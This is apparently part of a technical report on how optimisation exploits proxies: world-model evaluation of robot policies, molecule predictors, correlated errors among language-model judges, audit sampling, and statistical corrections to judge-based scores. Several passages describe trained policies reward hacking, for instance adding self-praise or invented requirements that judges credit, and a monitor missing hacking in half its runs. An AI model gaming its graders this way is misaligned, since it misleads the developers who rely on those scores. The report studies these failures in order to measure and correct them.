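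The same mistake occurs with real models. Davies and colleagues compared their world model with Wan2.2, an open video generator that they describe as fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks. Wan2.2's estimates correlated at 0.91 with success rates in LIBERO. The three best policies succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time, but Wan2.2 estimated 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so it ranked the best policy below the other two. With 300 attempts per policy, the three-point differences in success rate between neighbouring policies could be chance, but the underestimates of 12 to 18 points are much too large to be.

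### Current evaluations of robot policies

Four studies from 2026 report close agreement between a learned world model and a reference.

| Study | Policies | Trials | Reference | Judge of the generated video | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four types, at final and intermediate checkpoints | 20 starting positions for each of four tasks | Real robots | Task scores, such as the number of pieces swept into a tray | Strong positive correlation on every task |
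| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated attempts in total | Real robots (the RoboArena ranking) | GPT-4o | r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970 |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | 300 per policy | The LIBERO simulator | Image classifier | r = 0.99, ρ = 1.00 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 per policy | Real robots | GPT-5 | r = 0.983, ρ = 0.956, MMRV = 0.002 |

Davies and colleagues show only that one simulator can predict another. Any mistake in LIBERO's physics that their world model shares would raise the agreement between the two. They consider this their most important limitation, and they leave open whether their model could replace a physical robot in evaluations.

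The other three studies used real robots. Wang and colleagues chose starting positions from the range their world models were trained on, so their result applies to familiar conditions. In three of the four tasks, policies scored slightly higher in the world model than in reality. This bias matters more for predicting how often a robot will succeed than for comparing very different policies.

Jeon and colleagues' evaluation is the most extensive. Each policy controlled the simulated robot in 30-second attempts that started from images of real RoboArena trials. The 4,186 attempts amount to about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours to run on a powerful graphics processor. The correlation rose as they added trials.

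The correlation also depended on the judge and how it scored. With a simple success rate instead of the 0-to-5 scale, r fell from 0.989 to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and the original scale, r was 0.944. When GPT-4o could also use the wrist camera to decide whether the robot had succeeded, ρ fell from 0.970 to 0.862, probably because that view contains the most visual faults. If the researchers chose their scoring method after seeing how well each version matched these eight policies, the headline figure is somewhat too high for a new set of policies.

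They also edited the starting images to show spacecraft, mines and disaster sites, and the policies' scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking. This shows that the world model ranks the policies in much the same order when the background changes. Whether the policies would keep that order in a real mine is unknown, because the reference trials did not take place in a spacecraft or a mine.

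Tu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, judge success from the generated videos instead of measuring it directly. The success rates based on its verdicts differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the six policies. Because these are aggregate rates, GPT-5's errors and the world model's could partly cancel out.

The ranking was almost perfect. The reported statistics imply that HF-WM ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of policies correctly, separated one pair that had tied in reality, and tied two policies that had differed by one success in 90. The formula counts that missed difference only for the better policy, so MMRV is 1/90 divided by the number of policies, six, or about 0.002.

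However, HF-WM seems to have had an easier task than a simulator that interacts with the policy. It received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions, apparently recorded from the real run. If so, the actions contain clues about the real outcome. For example, if the robot missed the cup and tried again, the actions would include a second reach. Developers could not use such a replay to test a new policy before running it on a robot.

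### Training inside a world model

None of these comparisons tests whether a policy can exploit the world model, because the policies never trained on its scores. Suppose a world model wrongly lets a gripper lift a cup by touching its rim, and ordinary policies make that movement once in 1,000 attempts. The flaw would change their scores by about 0.1 percentage points and leave their ranking intact. But a policy trained in the model would receive a reward each time it touched the rim, and could learn to do so on every attempt.

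The result can be different when agents have trained on the scores used to judge them, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agents had. Across the five temperatures, the correlation between their scores in the learned game and in the real game is −0.91. The comparison with the robot studies is loose, since each of these agents had its own version of the learned game.

Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside their world model for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The image classifier was the only source of reward, and they used LIBERO only to measure the result. The policy's success rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in the world model and from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO, so the gain in LIBERO was almost as large (11.5 points compared with 11.8). But the run was deliberately short, and early gains are real even when further training overoptimises the reward. They measured success only before and after training,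 so we can't tell how much further the two scores would have risen together.

Using a world model to choose actions puts less optimization pressure on it than using it to train a policy. Tu and colleagues had a robot policy propose four possible movements at each step, used HF-WM to predict the result of each, and had another model pick the most promising. Success on 90 LIBERO tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. If the policy attempted each task once, that is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance.

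Wang and colleagues trained robot policies on data from a world model. A person steered the simulated robot through 100 demonstrations of each task, which the policies learned to imitate. The researchers then tested the policies on four tasks with real robots, with ten attempts each, and on one task in a physical simulator.

| Type of policy | Score after training on world-model data | Score after training on real data |
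|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Two of the three policies did about as well with simulated demonstrations as with real ones. The third, a large general-purpose policy called π0.5, scored nearly 16 points lower with simulated ones. Chance could have contributed to the drop, since there were only ten attempts per task, but π0.5 also tended to improve as the researchers replaced simulated data with real data.

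This is good evidence that a world model can produce useful training data, but weaker evidence about whether its flaws can be exploited. The person steering the robot was trying to do the task properly and had no reason to look for them. An algorithm that tries thousands of movements and keeps the ones that score well would be a harder test.

### Molecules that satisfy one predictor

Drug designers use property predictors, models that estimate a molecule's properties from its structure, such as whether it will block a protein involved in a disease. A search algorithm can propose and score thousands of molecules in the time it takes a laboratory to make and test one. *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (Renz et al., 2019) examined how much the gains in score from such a search depend on the particular predictor.

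For each of three proteins, the researchers split the molecules with known test results into two halves. They trained a predictor on the first half and let the search algorithms optimise its score. They also trained two control predictors, whose scores the algorithms never used. One learned from the first half, with different random choices during training, and the other learned from the second half.

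The optimised score rose more than the control scores. The gap between the optimised score and the control trained on the same data comes from quirks of one trained model. Any additional gap between the optimised score and the control trained on other data comes from quirks of the molecules in the first half.

Suppose all three predictors start at 0.2. The optimised score reaches 0.9, the control with the same data reaches 0.7, and the control with other data reaches 0.5. Of the apparent gain of 0.7, 0.2 is specific to the model, 0.2 is specific to the data, and 0.3 also appears on the second control. Even that 0.3 may be partly false. If chemists had tested only a narrow family of molecules, both halves of the data would share the same blind spots, and only a laboratory test could reveal the error.

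*Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) disputes the explanation, attributing the gap to the predictors and not to the search algorithms. It reports that with more suitable predictors, the algorithms produced molecules that scored highly with both the original predictor and the controls. This finding suggests an easy precaution, which is to check before any search whether predictors trained on different data agree about the highest-scoring known molecules. If they disagree, selecting for one predictor's score will inflate the apparent gain even with a faultless algorithm.

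A more recent approach keeps the search close to the predictors' training data. *A Data-Driven Generative Strategy to Avoid Reward Hacking in Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (Yoshizawa et al., 2025) describes a search for candidate cancer drugs that optimises several properties at once. Each property has its own predictor, which is reliable only for molecules that resemble its training data. If the similarity limits are too strict, no molecule may satisfy all of them, and if they are too loose, the search can reach molecules for which the predictions are unreliable. The method adjusts the limits automatically to find a workable overlap, and the molecules it designed included an already approved drug. However, it would tend to exclude a truly new kind of molecule, even one that worked, because such a molecule resembles little in the training data.

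## Why a proxy's failures are hard to see

Several of the proxies in earlier sections passed a check before they failed. Engineers had reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o-mini had agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria before a policy learned to exploit it. Developers usually compare a proxy with trusted labels on a sample of outputs, compare its judgments with those of other models, watch the score during training and run another benchmark at the end. All of these checks can give good results while the proxy is failing.

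### Audits sample ordinary outputs

Suppose one ordinary output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it an undeserved top score. If a reviewer checks N outputs chosen at random, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. If none has it, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the flaw affects fewer than about 3/N of all outputs.

| Outputs checked | Chance of including a one-in-1,000 flaw | Highest flaw rate consistent with finding none |
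|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Human evaluation in the Rwandan study cost $9.17 an answer. At that rate, checking 3,000 outputs would cost about $27,500, compared with about $1,800 for 200.

The reviewer may also see the flawed output without realizing that it matters. If the grader and the reviewer agree on 90% of outputs, a sample of 200 already contains about 20 disagreements, and the flawed output adds one more. The flaw lowers average agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about four points for a sample of that size.

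Training covers far more outputs than any audit. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy generated about a million answers, drawing 16 per prompt on each pass. At that scale, a flaw in one output per 1,000 would appear about 1,000 times, even if training never made it more common.

Some flaws are too rare for the policy to find during training. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why two runs showed no hacking in CHERRL, their training environment with a planted bias. An audit that misses such a flaw does no harm, but the developer cannot know in advance which flaws the policy will find.

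### Judges, policies and references share errors

A judge that has learned a false claim may give credit to an answer that repeats it. If the reference model has learned the same claim, comparing the two models' verdicts will not reveal the mistake. Shared mistakes were an obvious concern for the Mayo assistant, which ran on the same model as its judge, but different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

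Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. They measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time. Both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they actually agreed 75% of the time, their similarity would be 0.28. The full measure also takes into account the probability each model gives to every option.

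The researchers put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. They used the multiple-choice results to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could reflect accuracy, because better models may both resemble a good judge more closely and deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The evidence is correlational,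 because the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

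Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since many good models would choose the same option if it was wrong but tempting, or if it was right but the answer key marked it wrong.

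A judge that shares a model's wrong answers will mark them correct and will reject right answers to questions it gets wrong. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. So when a model becomes more accurate than its judge, the measured gain may be smaller than the real one.

### How much three agreeing judges are worth

A unanimous panel seems to offer independent confirmation, but correlated errors reduce its value. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of c, the average error of n judges varies as much as that of a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

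effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which answer was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.41, independent judges. With an error rate of 8%, this correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

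The effective number measures lost information and does not predict how often the majority will be right. Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have a correct majority 98.2% of the time. The real majority was right 93.3% of the time, little better than a single judge.

Errors were about as correlated between leading judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as between three Gemini models (0.40), so using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than a majority vote of the three leading judges.

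Counting correlated votes as independent also makes a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on sets of 100 pairs of answers. In 28% of the sets from one category, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant difference, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. In two other categories this happened in at most 2% of sets.

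*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar results on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and groups of three were equivalent to 1.69 on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

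### The proxy's own score keeps rising

Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the proxy score, so a rising score shows only that the optimisation is working. In CHERRL, the planted feature adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. Suppose the average clean score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 while the share of answers with the feature rises from 5% to 95%. The average reward then rises from 0.625 to 0.925, and a developer who could see only the reward would record a large gain.

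In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. The reference panel's score also peaked near the end with the strong judge, so the training judge's score was misleading only with the weak one.

Stopping too late lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs. For medical policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training score was between 0.45 and 1.81 percentage points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score. A developer would make a larger mistake by treating the whole rise in the training score as improvement.

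Wang and colleagues also tested whether the proxy score could help a monitor detect hacking. They had a language model examine the training outputs one step at a time, with and without the score. The model missed the hacking in three of six runs either way.

### A second benchmark can reward the same habits

A developer who doubts the training score may test the model on a benchmark. If the benchmark's judge rewards the same surface features as the training judge, that score will rise too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy trained against one judge did well on Arena-Hard-V2 partly by inventing requirements that the benchmark's judge treated as the user's own.

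The self-praising CHERRL policy that beat the cleanly trained one on Arena-Hard may be another case. It had become worse at following instructions, and its WritingBench score had fallen from 4.5 to 3.9, but a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have preferred it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the self-praise caused its Arena-Hard score, and the policy may have scored well because it kept its general abilities.

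A second benchmark is a better check on a gain in the first when a false gain is less likely to raise both scores. Suppose a developer thinks a gain has a 50% chance of being real, and a real gain would raise the second score 80% of the time. If a false gain would raise the second score only 10% of the time, a rise in that score increases the chance that the gain is real to 89%. If the two benchmarks' judges have similar biases and a false gain would raise the second score 60% of the time, the chance increases only to 57%.

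A benchmark can also expose one failure and miss another. HealthBench scores fell for the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, which helped to detect false credits. But scores rose steadily for the policy trained with the strong judge, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without a rubric. HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on things an answer should include, so it too can reward long, comprehensive answers.

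### Human references weaken on hard tasks

Developers can avoid some of these shared errors by using human labels, but on difficult tasks people disagree and miss mistakes. Suppose a grader gives pass-or-fail verdicts and is right a share g of the time, while the human labels are right a share q of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on a share

gq + (1 − g)(1 − q).

A perfect grader agrees with human labels only as often as the labels are correct, which is 99% of the time if they are 99% accurate and 90% of the time if they are 90% accurate. A grader that copied every human mistake would agree 100% of the time. Inaccurate labels also make graders harder to tell apart. If the labels are 75% accurate, graders with true accuracies of 95% and 85% agree with them 72.5% and 67.5% of the time, so a 10-point difference in accuracy shows up as only 5 points.

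The models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored about 80 on macro-F1 against experts' labels, which the researchers describe as within the range of agreement between human graders in earlier studies. In a separate test, each model matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The tests used different measures and answers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Where the models and experts disagreed, the expert labels alone are not enough to determine who was right.

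Kohli's data show that some apparent errors come from ambiguous questions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of these were in the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the reference label, so the judges may have sided with a large minority. But ambiguity does not explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The annotators were not specialists, so this is evidence about ambiguous language and not about the limits of expertise.

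The expert engineers who filtered the problems in SWE-bench Verified let through 82 that later reviewers found seriously flawed. The later reviewers had an advantage because they examined only problems that a capable model had repeatedly failed. Without such a hint, reviewers may find it harder to notice mistakes as models improve. Goel and colleagues warn that people may then rely more on model judges, just as those judges' mistakes become more alike.

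### When high agreement with people is enough

Developers may reasonably trust a proxy that agrees closely with human experts if they use it to evaluate a fixed system. The Mayo judge met this condition because its verdicts did not affect the assistant's answers.

High agreement can also justify mild selection if the human check was large enough. If reviewers check 3,000 outputs and never find a particular flaw, it probably occurs in fewer than one in 1,000. Best-of-10 would then draw a flawed output for at most about 1% of prompts. If they check only 200 outputs, that share could be as high as 14%. These limits assume that the reviewers would recognise the flaw, and that the policy and the prompts stay the same.

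Training changes the policy, so a judge's agreement with experts, measured beforehand, may not last. GPT-4o-mini agreed with medical experts' labels only about four points less than GPT-OSS-120B did, yet it gave about seven times as many false credits when Mahmoud and colleagues used the two as training judges. The judge with higher agreement was the better choice, but the difference in agreement gave little indication of how many more false credits GPT-4o-mini would give.

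Overall agreement also counts undeserved credits and undeserved rejections alike, although a policy can exploit only the credits. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B (91.0% compared with 90.4%), but it wrongly credited 7.7% of criteria, compared with 5.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. If people and the grader apply the same incomplete rubric, they can agree on every criterion, and their agreement won't show what the rubric leaves out.

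## Checking a proxy against a labelled sample

Developers can check a proxy by having qualified people judge a sample of outputs, then comparing the proxy's verdicts with theirs. The comparison shows how often the proxy is wrong and in which direction, and developers can use these error rates to correct a reported score. How far the result applies depends on which outputs they sampled and who judged them.

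### Collecting the labels

A developer first writes the target as a question a labeller can answer, such as "Could this patient safely follow this advice?" Labels on a rubric's criteria can test only how well the grader applies the rubric.

Labellers have to know the subject well enough to notice mistakes. In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), three research assistants graded 48 answers to specialist biology questions. None had studied biology beyond an introductory college course, and their scores differed from those of doctoral-level biologists by an average of 18.7% of the scale. A developer who used such labels as the reference would mistake many of the assistants' errors for errors by the proxy.

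The sample should include outputs from every system the developer wants to compare, at all levels of the proxy's scores. If 90% of outputs are good, 200 chosen at random will include only about 20 bad ones. If the proxy passed half of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad outputs it passes would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Adding outputs with low proxy scores usually gives the sample more bad ones.

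Labellers should not see the proxy's verdict, because it could sway their own. They also should not know which system produced an output, though that is hard to hide. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed the models' names from files before experts compared the work. The experts could still have guessed which model produced some of the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

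At least two people should label the same outputs independently, because how often they agree shows how clear the question is. If two physicians agree on only 78% of answers, a grader that agrees with each of them 78% of the time may be as accurate as they are. But it can still distort an average score more than they do if its mistakes are all too lenient or all too harsh.

### Measuring agreement

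Accuracy, or agreement, is the share of outputs where the grader's verdict matches the label. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. Statisticians also use sensitivity, the share of good outputs that pass, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that fail.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

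kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if they gave their verdicts independently but kept the same pass rates. The table shows three invented graders that each match 90% of the labels on 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad.

| Grader | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
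|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-all | 900 | 100 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 850 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.44 |
| Strict | 810 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.59 |

The pass-all grader never catches a bad output. The lenient grader gives exactly the right pass rate, 90%, although it misses half of the bad outputs. The strict grader catches 90% of the bad outputs but gives a pass rate of only 82%. The lenient grader is therefore better for estimating the overall pass rate, and the strict grader is better for filtering out bad outputs.

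Kappa also depends on the proportion of good and bad outputs in the sample. In a sample that was half good and half bad, the strict grader would have the same error rates but a kappa of 0.80. The Mayo Clinic's judge agreed with physicians on 93.4% of answers, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.84 because more than a quarter of the answers were wrong.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of high accuracy that shows little about a judge's skill. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 84% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate.

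Some graders give a probability instead of a verdict. Such a grader is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs it rates 80% likely to be good are good. A grader can be calibrated overall but still be wrong about particular groups. Among outputs it rates at 80%, for instance, 90% of the short answers might be good but only 70% of the long ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that aims to reduce calibration error within groups, but warns that it may not protect groups absent from the labelled data.

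A sample drawn by proxy score needs to be weighted to match the full set. Suppose a developer labels 100 outputs that the lenient grader passed and 100 that it failed. About six of the passes and 50 of the fails will be bad, so the grader will seem to pass only about 10% of bad outputs, when the real figure is 50%. The full set contains nine times as many passes as fails, so each sampled pass should count nine times as much as each sampled fail, which raises the estimate to 50%.

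How the labels are divided among groups also affects precision. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers with 200 labels, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they sampled equal numbers from each group and 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to group size. Sampling equally put too many labels on confidence levels that GPT-5.5 rarely used.

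### Correcting a pass rate

Like a test suite, any grader can pass some bad outputs and fail some good ones. If a developer knows its sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the observed one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

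Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on an old model's outputs, and passes 60% of them. The corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. The grader passes 70% of a new model's outputs, but the new model's bad outputs are more convincing, so the grader's specificity falls to 0.60. The new model's corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5%, so the reported gain of 10 points shrinks to about 1 point after correction.

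A developer who had measured the error rates only on the old model would apply its specificity of 0.80 to the new model and get a corrected rate of 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. The apparent gain would be 13 points, further from the true gain than the uncorrected 10 points.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the developer must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any error. Suppose the grader scores 1,000 outputs from each model, and experts label 100 good and 100 bad ones from each. Under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the 95% margins are about ±7 points for the old model, ±10 for the new one and ±12 for the difference. The data would be consistent with both no gain and a gain of 10 points.

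Experts could instead label 200 randomly chosen outputs from each model and ignore the grader. The margin of error for the difference between the models would then be about ±10 points, so in this example using the grader makes the comparison less precise.

Lee and colleagues calculate when using a grader reduces the number of labels needed. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even if it can score unlimited outputs for free. If both are 90%, the grader helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

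Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. Compared with direct labelling, using a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only six of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama 3.1 8B, would save about 30% of the labels, while Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 would require four times as many as direct labelling. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the judge's fees and the extra labelling needed to find enough good and bad examples.

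### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many proxy scores with a few labels is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data. Its simplest form is

estimate = average proxy score on unlabelled outputs + average of (label − proxy score) on labelled outputs.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 400 labelled outputs, it passes 71% while experts pass 62%, so its pass rate is 9 points too high. Subtracting those 9 points from 70% gives an estimate of 61% for the share of unlabelled outputs that experts would pass.

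The benefit depends on how closely the grader matches the labels on individual outputs. If it wrongly passed 48 of the 400 labelled outputs and wrongly failed 12, the 95% margin of error would be ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.8 for the labels alone. Without the grader, experts would have to label about 630 outputs to get the same precision.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the proxy scores by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the proxy is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73 and cuts the margin to ±3.5 points. For a grader no better than chance, the best weight is zero, which leaves only the labels.

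This guarantee holds however accurate the proxy is, but only if the labelled outputs are representative of the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues state that the simple version requires the difference between label and proxy score to follow the same distribution in both sets. The method also treats the labels as correct, so it estimates how many outputs the experts would pass, including any they would pass by mistake.

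The Rogan–Gladen formula instead assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If they stay at 0.95 and 0.80 while the true rate rises from the old model's 53.3% to 80%, the grader passes 80% of outputs and the formula correctly returns 80%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old model's 6.7-point gap and give 73.3%.

If specificity falls to 0.60, as it did for the new model in the earlier example, both methods overestimate the true rate when they use the old labels. The formula gives 66.7% and prediction-powered inference gives 63.3%, but the true rate is 54.5%. A developer needs labels on the new model's outputs to detect the fall in specificity.

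### Corrections with real judges

Several studies have tested corrections on cases where the true answer was known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated win rates for three pairs of models. When the judge was substantially biased, 90% confidence intervals based on its raw scores never contained the true win rate, while the PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

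Valid confidence intervals can still be wide. Lee and colleagues estimated six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Many reported gains of one model over another are smaller than that.

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

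| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

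Gemma was better at biology, but the raw scores put it well behind. Applying the same error rates to both models more than doubled the mistake. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead threefold, and its interval did not contain the true value.

The judge was the main problem. Fiedler measures judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, which is why the correction became so unstable.

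In mathematics, the two values of J did not differ significantly, but applying the same error rates to both models produced a false lead for Qwen. Developers therefore cannot assume that sharing error rates is safe because they found no clear difference in J, especially when two models are nearly tied. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and stating whether the models shared labels. If J is low or differs between models, he advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

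### Four published checks

Published checks of graders use different designs and measures. In HealthBench, OpenAI compared its grader with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' labels. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested judges for a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. GDPval and the RAND study compared automated graders with experts in several fields.

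| Proxy | Labelled sample | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: GPT-4.1 marks rubric criteria | 29,511 cases, each a response and one criterion, usually with two physicians | Macro-F1 of 0.709; 55% to 75% agreement with physicians | Physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time |
| PaperBench: o3-mini marks rubric requirements | Partial reproductions of five papers, graded by people | F1 of 0.83 | Random guessing scored 0.49 |
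| GDPval: a trained model picks the better of two pieces of work | Work on 220 tasks, compared by experts in the occupation | 66% agreement with experts | Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time |
| RAND: GPT-4.1 scores an output against a rubric | Four sets of 48 to 596 outputs, scored by experts | Average error of 3.8% to 13.4% of the scale | Nonexperts' average error was 15.9% and 18.7% on two of the sets |

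The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of passed outputs that are good), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for passes and the F1 score for fails. On HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' verdicts were passes, so a grader that passed everything would match 77% of them but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

Matching physicians is a modest standard on these data. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would agree 65% of the time. The actual physicians agreed about 78% of the time, a kappa of a little under 0.4. The table's range of 55% to 75% is lower than 78%, probably because its measure, like macro-F1, accounts for the high pass rate.

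Selecting physicians more carefully would not have helped much. Differences in overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and 81.8% remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Developers may therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by supplying the missing details, though missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

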